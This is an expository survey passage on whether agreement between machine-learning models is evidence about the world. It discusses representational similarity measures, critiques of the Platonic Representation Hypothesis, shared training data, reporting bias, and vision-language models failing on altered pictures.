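Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their estimates, which took about 5,700 hours on a graphics processor even though each model had only 67 million parameters. The same check on much larger models would have required too much computation. Researchers therefore often test the effect of removing examples on small models and assume that large ones would respond the same way.

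There is some evidence that small models can predict how changes to training data affect larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of datasets. The losses of the two sizes were highly correlated, although the small models used 175 times less computation. The strength of the correlation depended on the test and on the size of the small model. Marosi and Antal used models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how removing data would delay six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, and their predictions were close on average.

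Both studies compared whole datasets or skills, and agreement between small and large models is less certain for individual documents. Grosse and colleagues found that the influential examples changed considerably with model size. In small models, these examples tended to share words with the query, a pattern that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also reports. In larger models, they shared fewer words with the query. Researchers might therefore be able to use a small model to judge whether a subject matters, but not to reliably identify the page a large model learned it from.

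Repetition makes it hard to trace a pattern to individual examples at any scale. Suppose a false story appears on a thousand websites and any fifty copies would be enough for a model to learn it. Removing one copy changes nothing, so an accurate estimate of each copy's effect is close to zero, and so is the sum of all thousand estimates. Yet removing all the copies would remove the story from the model. The researcher therefore has to group the copies before estimating or removing anything, which is easy for exact duplicates but harder for a story worded differently on each site. Kowal and colleagues grouped examples by the autoencoder features they activate, which can bring together texts with different wording, but the groups then depend on the autoencoder and its seed.

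## Measuring whether different models agree

Comparing existing models takes much less compute than retraining a large model without certain examples. If models with different designs arrange the same things in the same way, the quirks of a single model can't be the reason. But agreement is hard to measure, because some popular measures give high scores to models that have nothing in common.

### Comparing similarities instead of activations

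Two models' activations on the same input can't be meaningfully compared number by number, because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, leaves a model's output unchanged, so the fifth neuron in one model has no special relation to the fifth in another. Training from a different random start can also rotate or rescale the activations as a whole. The layers may also differ in size, with 768 numbers in one model and 4,096 in another.

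Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, get around this by first measuring how similar each pair of items is within each model, then comparing the two sets of similarities. Let the rows of X be one model's activation vectors for n items, and the rows of Y the other model's vectors for the same items, after subtracting each neuron's average. The matrix K = XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of items in the first model, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the second. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

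CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²),

where the sums run over all pairs of items. It ranges from 0 to 1, and reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations doesn't change it.

A measure could ignore every invertible linear transformation, since the next layer of a network could undo it. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure generally gives the same score to all layers that have at least as many neurons as there are items. CKA avoids this problem. It also identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts, where earlier measures failed.

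CKA takes every pair of items into account, including pairs that have little to do with each other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score considers only the items closest to each one. If N_X(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in the first model, and N_Y(i) the same for the second, the score is

(1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The two measures can disagree completely. Here are six words in three imaginary models that have only one neuron each:

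| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | −11 | −1 | −10 |
| dog | −9 | 1 | −4 |
| car | −1 | −11 | −3 |
| van | 1 | −9 | 3 |
| oak | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| elm | 11 | 11 | 10 |

When each model has one neuron, CKA is the squared correlation between their activations. Models A and B pair up the words the same way but put the pairs in a different order. Their neighbour score for k = 1 is 1, while their CKA is (206/406)² ≈ 0.26. Models A and C put all six words in the same order but space them differently, so the nearest word to "dog" is "cat" in one and "car" in the other. Their CKA is 298² / (406 × 250) ≈ 0.87, but only "cat" and "elm" keep their nearest neighbour, for a score of 0.33.

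### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about agreement between models comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that neural networks, even those trained on different kinds of data, are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and better models are supposed to recover more of the reality behind them.

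"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different models' representations to converge. A model that has to perform many tasks has fewer suitable representations available, a larger model is more likely to find the best one, and neural networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper also proves convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces one picture and one sentence. In that world, two pictures occur close together as often as the corresponding sentences do. Some training methods make the inner product of two items match their pointwise mutual information, which is calculated from these frequencies, up to a constant. The inner products are therefore the same for pictures and sentences. A similar argument derives a circle of months from word counts alone.

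Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a photograph.

The main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Vision models processed the pictures, and language models trained only on text processed the captions. The score for each pair of models was the highest neighbour score, with k = 10, across all pairs of their layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP scored highest, as expected of a vision model that learned from captions.

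The scores were low. The highest was 0.16, so a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give 10/1,023 ≈ 0.0098, or about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain. More detailed captions raised the score, so the low scores come partly from what short captions leave out.

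They had tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They argue that a measure need not capture exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but choosing a measure after seeing the results makes finding a trend more likely. Later studies have therefore tested the trend with other measures and more data.

### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

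Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that two models can get a high CKA without having anything in common. Suppose that each model has d neurons and that all activations for the n items are random. CKA then averages roughly

d / (n + d).

With 1,024 items, the CKA between two models with random activations is 0.11 for 128 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. It rises with width because random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another. In both models, every item is then similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to every other item, and this shared pattern raises their CKA. Real activations are less random, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it still grows with width. More capable language models tend to be wider, so their CKA can rise for this reason alone.

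The neighbour score doesn't have this problem. Its chance level is k/(n − 1), whatever the number of neurons.

Reporting only the score of the best-matching pair of layers inflates both measures. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model have 384 pairs of layers between them, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess grows at most in proportion to √(log M) for M pairs, which is slow but still favours deeper models.

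To correct for width and depth together, they compare each score with scores from shuffled data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, T.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random caption. Use the same shuffle for all layers, compute every score again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step 200 to 500 times.
4. Sort these highest scores together with T, and take the value 95% of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
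5. Report (T − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

If T is 0.40 and τ is 0.30, for example, the calibrated score is 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.14. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. Shuffling breaks only the link between pictures and captions and leaves each model's activations unchanged, so width and depth affect the shuffled scores too. The procedure assumes that all items are interchangeable. If the collection contains groups, such as many photographs of the same building, the shuffles have to preserve them.

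Gröger and colleagues applied this to the same 1,024 pictures and captions, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
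| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA uses a formula that removes the effect of width on average, so most of its remaining trend presumably came from picking the best layers. Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size. That fits the second row better than the first, since a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero. A correlation of that size is also quite uncertain with only 12 language models from three families.

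Calibration removed much of CKA's trend, but all 204 pairs still scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure. A version of CKA that emphasises distances between close items showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models that agreed on the whole arrangement would also agree on neighbourhoods.

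### What happens with millions of pictures

The neighbour score also depends on the gallery, the collection in which each model's neighbours are found. Suppose the query is a picture of a sports car from the side, with a caption that names the car. If the gallery contains only one other car, that car will probably be the nearest neighbour of both the picture and the caption. If the gallery contains ten thousand cars, the nearest picture may show a different car from the same angle, while the nearest caption may belong to a picture of the same car from the front. Both neighbours are sensible, but they no longer match.

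Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this effect using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. They kept the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million Wikipedia pictures and then to 15 million from LAION. Between the original gallery and the largest, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

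A larger gallery makes any match harder, so they repeated the test with pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. As the gallery grew to a million, two sizes of OpenLLaMA continued to share the nearest neighbour for 59% to 62% of captions, and two sizes of DINOv2 did so for 35% to 45% of pictures. DINOv2 and CLIP matched less often, but their score also fell much less than the scores between pictures and text. Captions of around 500 words, written by Google's Gemini, raised the scores between pictures and text, but neither these captions nor larger models nor models from other families stopped the decline.

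Chance overlap also falls, from 0.0098 with 1,024 items to less than 0.000001 with 15 million, so agreement rises from about 14 times the chance level to about 12,000 times. Koepke and colleagues give the second figure as about 800, apparently because they used the chance level for a million items. They argue that this ratio doesn't matter, because identical representations would have the same neighbours in a gallery of any size. That is a good answer to the claim that models are converging on one representation, but it is less convincing as an argument that their agreement is only coarse.

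A rough calculation shows why. If both models picked ten neighbours at random from the same group of m items, they would share 10/m of them on average. A score of 0.135 therefore corresponds to a group of 74 items out of 1,024, and a score of 0.008 to 1,250 out of 15 million, which is quite specific. But Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches in the large galleries were near-copies they had failed to remove. Without these, the score would be lower and the group larger, so it is unclear how specific the agreement is.

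The score hardly changed when k grew in proportion to the gallery, always covering the nearest 1% of items. They base their reading of Gröger and colleagues on this result, since that study used ten neighbours out of 1,024, also about 1%. In a gallery of 15 million, the nearest 1% would be 150,000 pictures, which few people would call a local neighbourhood. On this view, the neighbour score that survived calibration and the CKA trend that didn't both measure the same broad categories. The original Wikipedia captions were also very short, which limits how much agreement any measure can find.

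The objection applies to the word "local", not to the findings that chance does little to inflate the neighbour score and that the score rises with capability in the small gallery. But that rise also depends on the scale. With a million pictures, it disappeared for k = 10 and returned for k = 10,000.

The trend may also have stopped with newer models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original 1,024 pictures and fitted a line to the models that Huh and colleagues had used. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line predicted the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than their average agreement would have. On two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued. They compared the language models only with versions of DINOv2, so a better vision model might reveal further gains.

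To find what pictures and text share, one study compared vision and language models using long captions and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. By CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, agreement between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of the agreement between two vision models. By a stricter measure, which ranks all pairs of items by distance and correlates the rankings of two models, it was only 51% to 58%. The correlation between vision and language models was highest, at 0.75, with only the three strongest patterns of variation in each model, and fell to 0.55 when the rest were included. The weaker patterns aren't just noise, because vision models agree on them with each other, and so do language models.

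Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text share coarse categories but organise the details differently. One of their results fits this less well. When they ranked distances only within a class, such as photographs of one dog breed, vision and language models agreed 77% to 85% as much as vision models agreed with each other. That percentage was lower when they ranked all pairs, which suggests that long captions convey some fine detail too.

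### Which items are close, and how close

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) raised a different objection to the Aristotelian view. The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. If the two give different results, the cause could be either the local-global difference or the use of distances.

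To separate them, the researchers needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all n items with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. The score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share. After the same calibration, this score rose with model capability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

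They take this as evidence that convergence is not only local. But a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. A measure based on the tree would therefore almost inevitably resemble the neighbour score. Comparing only the longer links between clusters would be more informative.

They then made both measures depend on distance by giving each shared link the weight

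exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling, and τ is now a tolerance. A smaller τ demands a closer match. The table shows how much of the original score remained on average.

| Tolerance τ | Neighbour score | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the tolerance in the last row, a difference of only 3% in length reduces a link's weight to about 5%, so the scores had to fall, as You and colleagues acknowledge. They rely more on the trend with capability, which flattened as the distances had to match more closely. This happened with both measures, which supports their view that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are. The trend also flattened with videos and their captions. However, the main experiment used the original 1,024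 pictures, so Koepke and colleagues' objection to small galleries applies here too.

After these corrections, the models still agree well above chance about which things belong together. There is much less evidence that models trained on pictures and models trained on text share exact distances or the same closest neighbours, or that they are still becoming more alike. Models trained on the same kind of data agree far more closely.

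A broad grouping that appears in both vision and language models is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. If a fine detail appears in only one of them, that is weak evidence of an artefact, because even genuine details often fail to carry over between pictures and text. Agreement also doesn't show whether the models have learned about the same world or only from the same web pages. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related point that similarity scores of this kind cannot settle what a representation is about.

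## What agreement shows when models share training data

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 come from different companies, but both learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", probably from the same web pages. Their agreement therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that the technique exists. Many models have web pages in common in their training data. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, and that GPT, Llama and PaLM were also trained on Wikipedia and books.

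### The argument from independent observers

Someone who can see and touch a table has better evidence that it is there than someone who can only see it. The philosopher Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if several independent methods reach it, and treats robustness as a way to tell real things from the products of a single method. If m methods fail independently, each with probability p, the probability that they all fail is pᵐ. Five such methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in 100,000 times.

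This calculation is worthless without independence. Wimsatt warns of "illusory robustness", where methods only seem independent, and gives an example from biology. Group selection is the idea that evolution can favour a trait because it helps a whole group. Biologists had published twelve mathematical models of it, and almost all predicted that it would rarely matter. Michael Wade then bred flour beetles and found that group selection could overpower selection among individuals. When he went back to the twelve models, he found five unrealistic assumptions that each made group selection look weaker. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared opinion doesn't explain the agreement.

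Independence is hard to define precisely here. Two good thermometers in the same room give similar readings, so their results are statistically dependent, as they should be. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that one well-known defence of agreement between scientific models relies on a kind of probabilistic independence that models cannot have. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, also rejects the usual probabilistic definitions and outlines an eliminative account, on which a new observation is valuable if it can rule out a competing explanation for the agreement so far. This account is easier to apply to generative models, because a researcher can ask what each additional model would rule out.

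### What a fifth model adds

Suppose several image generators put a red umbrella in a third of their street scenes. Red umbrellas may really be that common (probability 0.3), they may be an artefact of a web crawl that all the generators share (0.2), or they may be a quirk of an individual model (0.5). All the probabilities in this example are invented. If either of the first two explanations is true, each generator shows the pattern with probability 0.9. If the third is true, the other generators would show it only by coincidence, so for simplicity every generator gets a probability of 0.1.

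After k generators have shown the pattern, the probabilities of the three explanations are proportional to 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ, 0.2 × 0.9ᵏ and 0.5 × 0.1ᵏ.

| Generators that agree | Genuine structure | Artefact of the shared crawl | Quirk of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.540 | 0.360 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.395 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.400 | less than 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.400 | less than 0.001 |

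Agreement from a second generator nearly rules out a quirk of one model as the explanation. Agreement from a fifth raises the probability of genuine structure by less than 0.0001, and a hundred more generators could not raise it above 0.6, because an artefact of the shared crawl would explain their agreement just as well as a pattern in real umbrellas.

A generator trained on traffic-camera footage, used in place of the fifth generator, should show the pattern with probability 0.9 if red umbrellas are really common, but only 0.1 if they are an artefact of the crawl. Seeing the pattern would raise the probability of genuine structure from 0.60 to 0.93, and not seeing it would lower it to 0.14. Real crawls overlap only partly, so another web-trained model usually provides more evidence than the fifth generator in this example and less than the traffic-camera model.

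### Models with separate training examples

Li and colleagues trained pairs of small models that shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples, and measured each pair's similarity with CKA. Similarity generally rose with overlap in image classifiers and small language models, with a few exceptions in a simple image generator. In another experiment, both models received the same pictures but different labels. For example, one model's labels gave the shape in each picture and the other's gave the digit. Making the labels more alike also made the models more similar. Developers who train their models for the same purposes can therefore expect some agreement beyond what shared data produces.

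The models in each pair had the same design, and even when they shared no training examples, their examples came from the same collection. Such models are therefore still far from independent, as a study of image generators shows more clearly.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023) trained pairs of diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise, on separate sets of celebrity photographs. They filtered out duplicates so that no photograph would be in both sets, then started both models from the same random noise. With up to 100 photographs each, the models reproduced pictures from their own sets. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of those pictures. With 100,000, the two models generated nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled the closest photographs in either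 set.

This is strong evidence that the faces did not come from accidents in individual photographs. If one model had kept producing a woman with red cheeks because of a few odd pictures in its training set, we would not expect the other model to do the same.

But the test can't detect a bias that both sets share. Suppose half of the photographs in the collection show a smile. Two random sets of 100,000 will typically differ by only about 0.2 percentage points in their share of smiles, so both models will learn to draw smiles about half the time, whether or not people smile that much when no photographer is around. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalisation as the absence of differences due to the choice of training examples, and say that this definition is "agnostic to model bias", where bias means any systematic distance between the model and the truth.

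They also found that the network's design can produce agreement. In one experiment, each picture showed a disk, and the pictures varied in five ways: the disk's position in two directions, its size, its brightness, and the brightness of the background. When removing a little noise, an ideal network would preserve only those five kinds of variation, but the trained network also preserved wavy patterns along the disk's edge and in the background. Two networks with this design could therefore agree on waves that exist in neither the pictures nor the world.

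### Telling web datasets apart

Datasets collected in different ways should have different biases, and a classifier can test whether they do. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) revived a 2011 game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier guesses which dataset a picture comes from. They used six large datasets, including photographs from Flickr, pictures from Wikipedia, and LAION. Researchers have also run this test on licence plates and brain scans, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

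Liu and He trained a network on a million pictures from each of three datasets to identify which dataset a picture came from. In their main test, it was right for 84.7% of new pictures, while guessing would give 33.3%. A tiny network with 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%, so fairly simple clues must account for much of the accuracy. When they instead divided one dataset at random into several pretend datasets, the classifier could only memorise individual pictures, and the task soon became unworkable. The celebrity photographs were divided in much the same way. If a classifier can't tell two training sets apart, agreement between models trained on them can't reveal the bias of the collection.

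Across all 20 possible trios of datasets, the network's accuracy was above 80% for 16 and between 62.8% and 72.1% for the other four. Those are the four trios that contain both LAION and DataComp, which both come from Common Crawl. A classifier that always recognised the third dataset but guessed between these two would score 66.7%, so the network apparently could barely tell them apart. A model trained on DataComp is therefore a poor check on one trained on LAION, even though different teams filtered the two datasets. A model trained on Wikipedia's pictures would be a better check.

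Even if a classifier can accurately tell two datasets apart, the datasets may still share a bias. The classifier might recognise Flickr by its landscapes and Wikipedia by its diagrams, while both contain too many red umbrellas. Before relying on agreement about umbrellas between models trained on these datasets, a researcher would have to compare the umbrella images in each.

### Different questions about the same map

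In an artificial world, a researcher can change the training data completely while keeping the underlying facts the same. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the positions of 5,075 real cities to generate seven kinds of exercise, such as finding the distance between two cities, the angle formed by three, or whether two lines between cities cross. The models learned from the cities' code numbers and the answers to the exercises, never from coordinates.

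Models trained on a single kind of exercise arranged the cities differently. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, training on angles produced a surface, and training on compass directions produced distinct clusters. Even models trained on the same exercise with different seeds varied considerably. Models trained on two kinds of exercise were much more alike, including pairs that had no exercise in common, and their average CKA in the middle layers was about 0.85. Adding a third kind of exercise didn't raise the average further in most of those layers. Since all the models had the same design, the increase can't be explained by CKA's tendency to rise with a network's width.

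This supports one of the reasons Huh and colleagues gave for convergence, that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. It is also a favourable case for the argument from agreement, because the models with no exercise in common shared only the map and their design. In a model trained on all seven exercises, even a simple plot of the activations, without a probe, showed a recognisable world map.

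However, every answer came from the same list of coordinates. If the list had put London in Spain, all the exercises would have repeated the mistake, and the models would presumably have converged on a map with London in Spain. A later part of the study supports this. Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-exercise model further on one kind of exercise that included them. Training on angles also improved the model at the other kinds of exercise about Atlantis, but training on distances did not. A model can therefore add places that don't exist to its map, as long as the data about them is consistent. Many errors in web text contradict one another, which should make it harder for models to agree on them, but text that repeats a popular myth can be as consistent as the data about Atlantis.

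### Shared mistakes

Language models tend to fail on the same problems. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 14 models from eight families the same 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. Accuracy ranged from 24.5% to 70.9%. If the models had failed independently, the expected number of problems that all 14 got wrong would have been about 0.02, but the actual number was 24.

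Models fail on the same problems partly because some problems are hard for all of them. Models that fail on the same problem may also give different wrong answers. The count of shared failures therefore rules out the independence that Wimsatt's formula requires, but it doesn't show that the models learned the same falsehoods from the web.

Different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests. In a 2025 study that Li and colleagues describe, Wenger and Kenett gave creative prompts to a broad range of models and to people, and the models' responses were much less varied than the people's. Shared web text could be the reason, but so could post-training, if the raters at different companies have similar tastes. Repeating the comparison with base models would help separate the two explanations.

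Usama and Chang also compared the models' activations. CKA averaged 0.897 on hard problems, which at most four models solved, and 0.830 on easy ones, which at least ten solved. The two groups contain similar numbers of problems, so chance should inflate both scores about equally. The neighbour score also showed more agreement on the hard problems. In mathematics, the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Greater similarity between models is therefore not a reliable sign that they are right.

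*The Concept of Representation in ML* describes a related puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose something in the brain becomes active at the sight of a dog or of a horse in bad light. It seems to represent dogs and to misrepresent the horse as one, but the pattern of activity alone is equally consistent with it representing "dog or badly lit horse". If two models both confuse the horse with a dog, their shared error counts as agreement in a similarity score.

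### Untrained models that agree

Models can have similar representations even before training. On the same 800 problems, Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from network design, and that training makes models less similar.

The CKA score of 0.864 is less impressive than it looks, because chance inflates CKA in wide models. With 800 problems, completely random activations would score about 0.66 at the smallest model's width of 1,536 neurons per layer, and about 0.84 at 4,096, the width of a model such as Mistral 7B. Most of the 0.864 could therefore be chance inflation, although these figures are not a fair baseline for the trained models, whose activations are far from random. Shuffling the problems, as Gröger and colleagues do with captions, would give each group its own baseline.

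The neighbour score is a better guide, since width doesn't inflate it. Untrained models shared 59.2% of their five nearest neighbours and trained models 43.5%, while chance would give about 0.6% (5/799). Separating the four sets of problems alone doesn't explain the agreement between untrained models, since choosing neighbours at random from the 200 problems in the same set would give only about 2.5%. Untrained models presumably group problems that have similar lengths or many words in common. Trained models may agree less often but about something more interesting, such as what the problems mean.

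Whether training makes models less similar also depends on the layer. Between trained models, CKA was zero in the input layer, 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep layers. The average of the three is 0.62, close to the reported 0.612, so the input layer may be the main reason the trained models scored lower overall than the untrained ones. In the middle layers, the trained models scored higher than the untrained models' average.

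### Agreement between text and images

One argument that models converge on reality is that language models and vision models agree with each other. A misread column in a scanned article can't affect a model that learns only from photographs. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with 25 vision models and 19 language models.

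They compare directions instead of neighbours. Two maps of a city may put the station and the museum at different places on the page but still agree on the direction from one to the other. To compare two models a and b, they first rotate one model's activations to match the other's as well as possible, using 10,000 pictures and their captions. For pairs of new items i and j, they then compute

cos(a_i − a_j, b_i − b_j),

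which is 1 if both models have the same direction from i to j and 0 if the directions are unrelated. The average was 0.73 between language models, 0.45 between vision models and 0.31 between the two kinds. When they averaged many examples of each concept, such as "dog", the figures rose to 0.91, 0.73 and 0.49. Untrained networks scored close to zero, so the design of the networks can't explain the agreement on this measure. Shang and colleagues also adjust the activations so that every direction varies equally, which may be why the superficial similarities between untrained models disappear.

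Some evidence suggests that shared data doesn't fully explain the agreement. DINO, which learns from pictures without captions, agreed with Llama 3 about as well as CLIP did (0.306 and 0.311), so the agreement doesn't depend on training with captions. A vision model trained on ImageNet also agreed moderately (0.38) with a CLIP model trained on web images. Among vision models trained with the same method, the choice of dataset made little difference.

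The agreement is therefore unlikely to come from individual documents, or from peculiarities found only in text or only in pictures. It is unclear how much of the gap between 0.73 and 0.31 is due to text that the language models share, since short captions would lower the second figure even if those models had no documents in common.

Text and pictures can also have the same bias, because the same people often choose both. A travel site that publishes sunny photographs of a rainy city will probably describe the city as sunny too. A language model trained on the descriptions and a vision model trained on the photographs would agree that the city is sunny, and both would be wrong. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their language models were trained on overlapping web data, as were many of their vision models, and that separating shared data from a shared world "remains an open question".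 A vision model trained on footage from fixed cameras would be a better check on the city's weather, because the cameras keep recording when it rains.

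## Cases where the corpus and the world disagree

When web-trained models agree with one another, they may be right about the world, or they may be repeating the same mistake from the web. To find out which, researchers can look for cases where the corpus suggests one answer and the facts another, and check which answer the model gives. These cases take effort to find because people mostly describe things as they are, so researchers often make their own.

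### What people leave out

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that English text mentions murders far more often than breathing, and people's heads far more often than their gallbladders, although nearly everyone has one of each. They used the term "reporting bias" for this gap between how often people mention something and how often it occurs. Captions show the same bias when they specify that a mechanic is a woman.

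Suppose that 950 of 1,000 sheep are white and the other 50 are black, and that writers mention the colour of 2% of the white sheep and 60% of the black ones. They will then describe 19 sheep as white and 30 as black. A language model that learned this text perfectly would expect a sheep with a stated colour to be black, even though 95% of the sheep are white.

*The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and others, 2021) asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and compared their answers with how often text pairs each object with each colour. The colours that language models predicted correlated more strongly with the text than with people's answers. Models that had also trained on pictures came closer to people's answers. The result may not hold for later models, which were trained on far more text, including plain statements that sheep are white. It also depends on the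 question, because "black" can be a good guess at the next word in a story about a sheep even though it is a bad answer to a question about sheep in general.

### Clocks and five-legged dogs

Advertisers usually photograph watches with the hands near ten past ten. A real clock is within five minutes of that time for only 11 of the 720 minutes on its dial, or about 1.5%. A generator that draws most of its clocks at ten past ten is therefore reproducing a convention of advertising photography rather than the range of times real clocks show. Earlier image generators were notorious for this, even when the prompt asked for another time. A newer generator may draw requested times correctly but still default to ten past ten when the prompt mentions no time.

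In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models that answer questions about pictures. They showed the models familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. The models answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they were right only 17% of the time on average, and 2% of the time on questions about animals' legs. About 76% of their answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the normal versions.

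The models' image encoders seem to represent the extra legs. A linear probe on the encoders' activations counted legs with 95% accuracy, although traces left by the image editor might have helped. Removing the backgrounds raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, so familiar scenes probably make the models more likely to give the usual answer.

Knowledge from the web can't be the whole explanation, because the models also completed patterns they had just seen. In another test, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a pattern, then changed one cell. No corpus contained these grids, yet 43% of the models' answers about the changed cell matched the pattern in the surrounding cells.

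Testing a model on altered pictures shows how much it relies on what it has learned, but not whether what it learned is true. A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs has learned genuine structure, since dogs do have four legs, but has applied it where it should have used the picture. By contrast, a generator that tends to draw clocks at ten past ten has learned a data artefact, because most clocks don't show that time.

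Newer models do better but still make many of these mistakes. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and the same rabbit with four ears. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%, and the best model, the open Gemma-4-31B, reached 64.6% on the altered pictures. When the models got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual number 77% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. They made this mistake more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

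The models answered these questions without reasoning first. Turning reasoning on in four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points, and warning models that pictures might be altered raised it by 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues did not test the two commercial models with reasoning on, and stronger models have appeared since. Their results show how models from mid-2026 answered without reasoning, but not how often the best current systems make such mistakes when they reason first.

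The comparison with people is also a little unfair. People scored 97.5% on the altered pictures, but each answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual mistakes. In the earlier study by Vo and colleagues, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

Results also depend on the wording of the question and the style of the picture. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 78.3% on ordinary pictures and 46.7% on altered ones, but their prompts drew attention to the usual answer before asking the question. In *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, Batra (2025) reported nine correct answers out of nine. One was about a six-legged cat, drawn as an orange ellipse on six sticks against a blank background, above the words "Count carefully!"

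*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tests models on pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. It asks what colour the object is and what colour such objects usually are, and analyses only the pictures for which the model answers both questions correctly. If the model then fails a new question about one of these pictures, the cause can't be that it is unable to recognise the object's colour or doesn't know the usual one.

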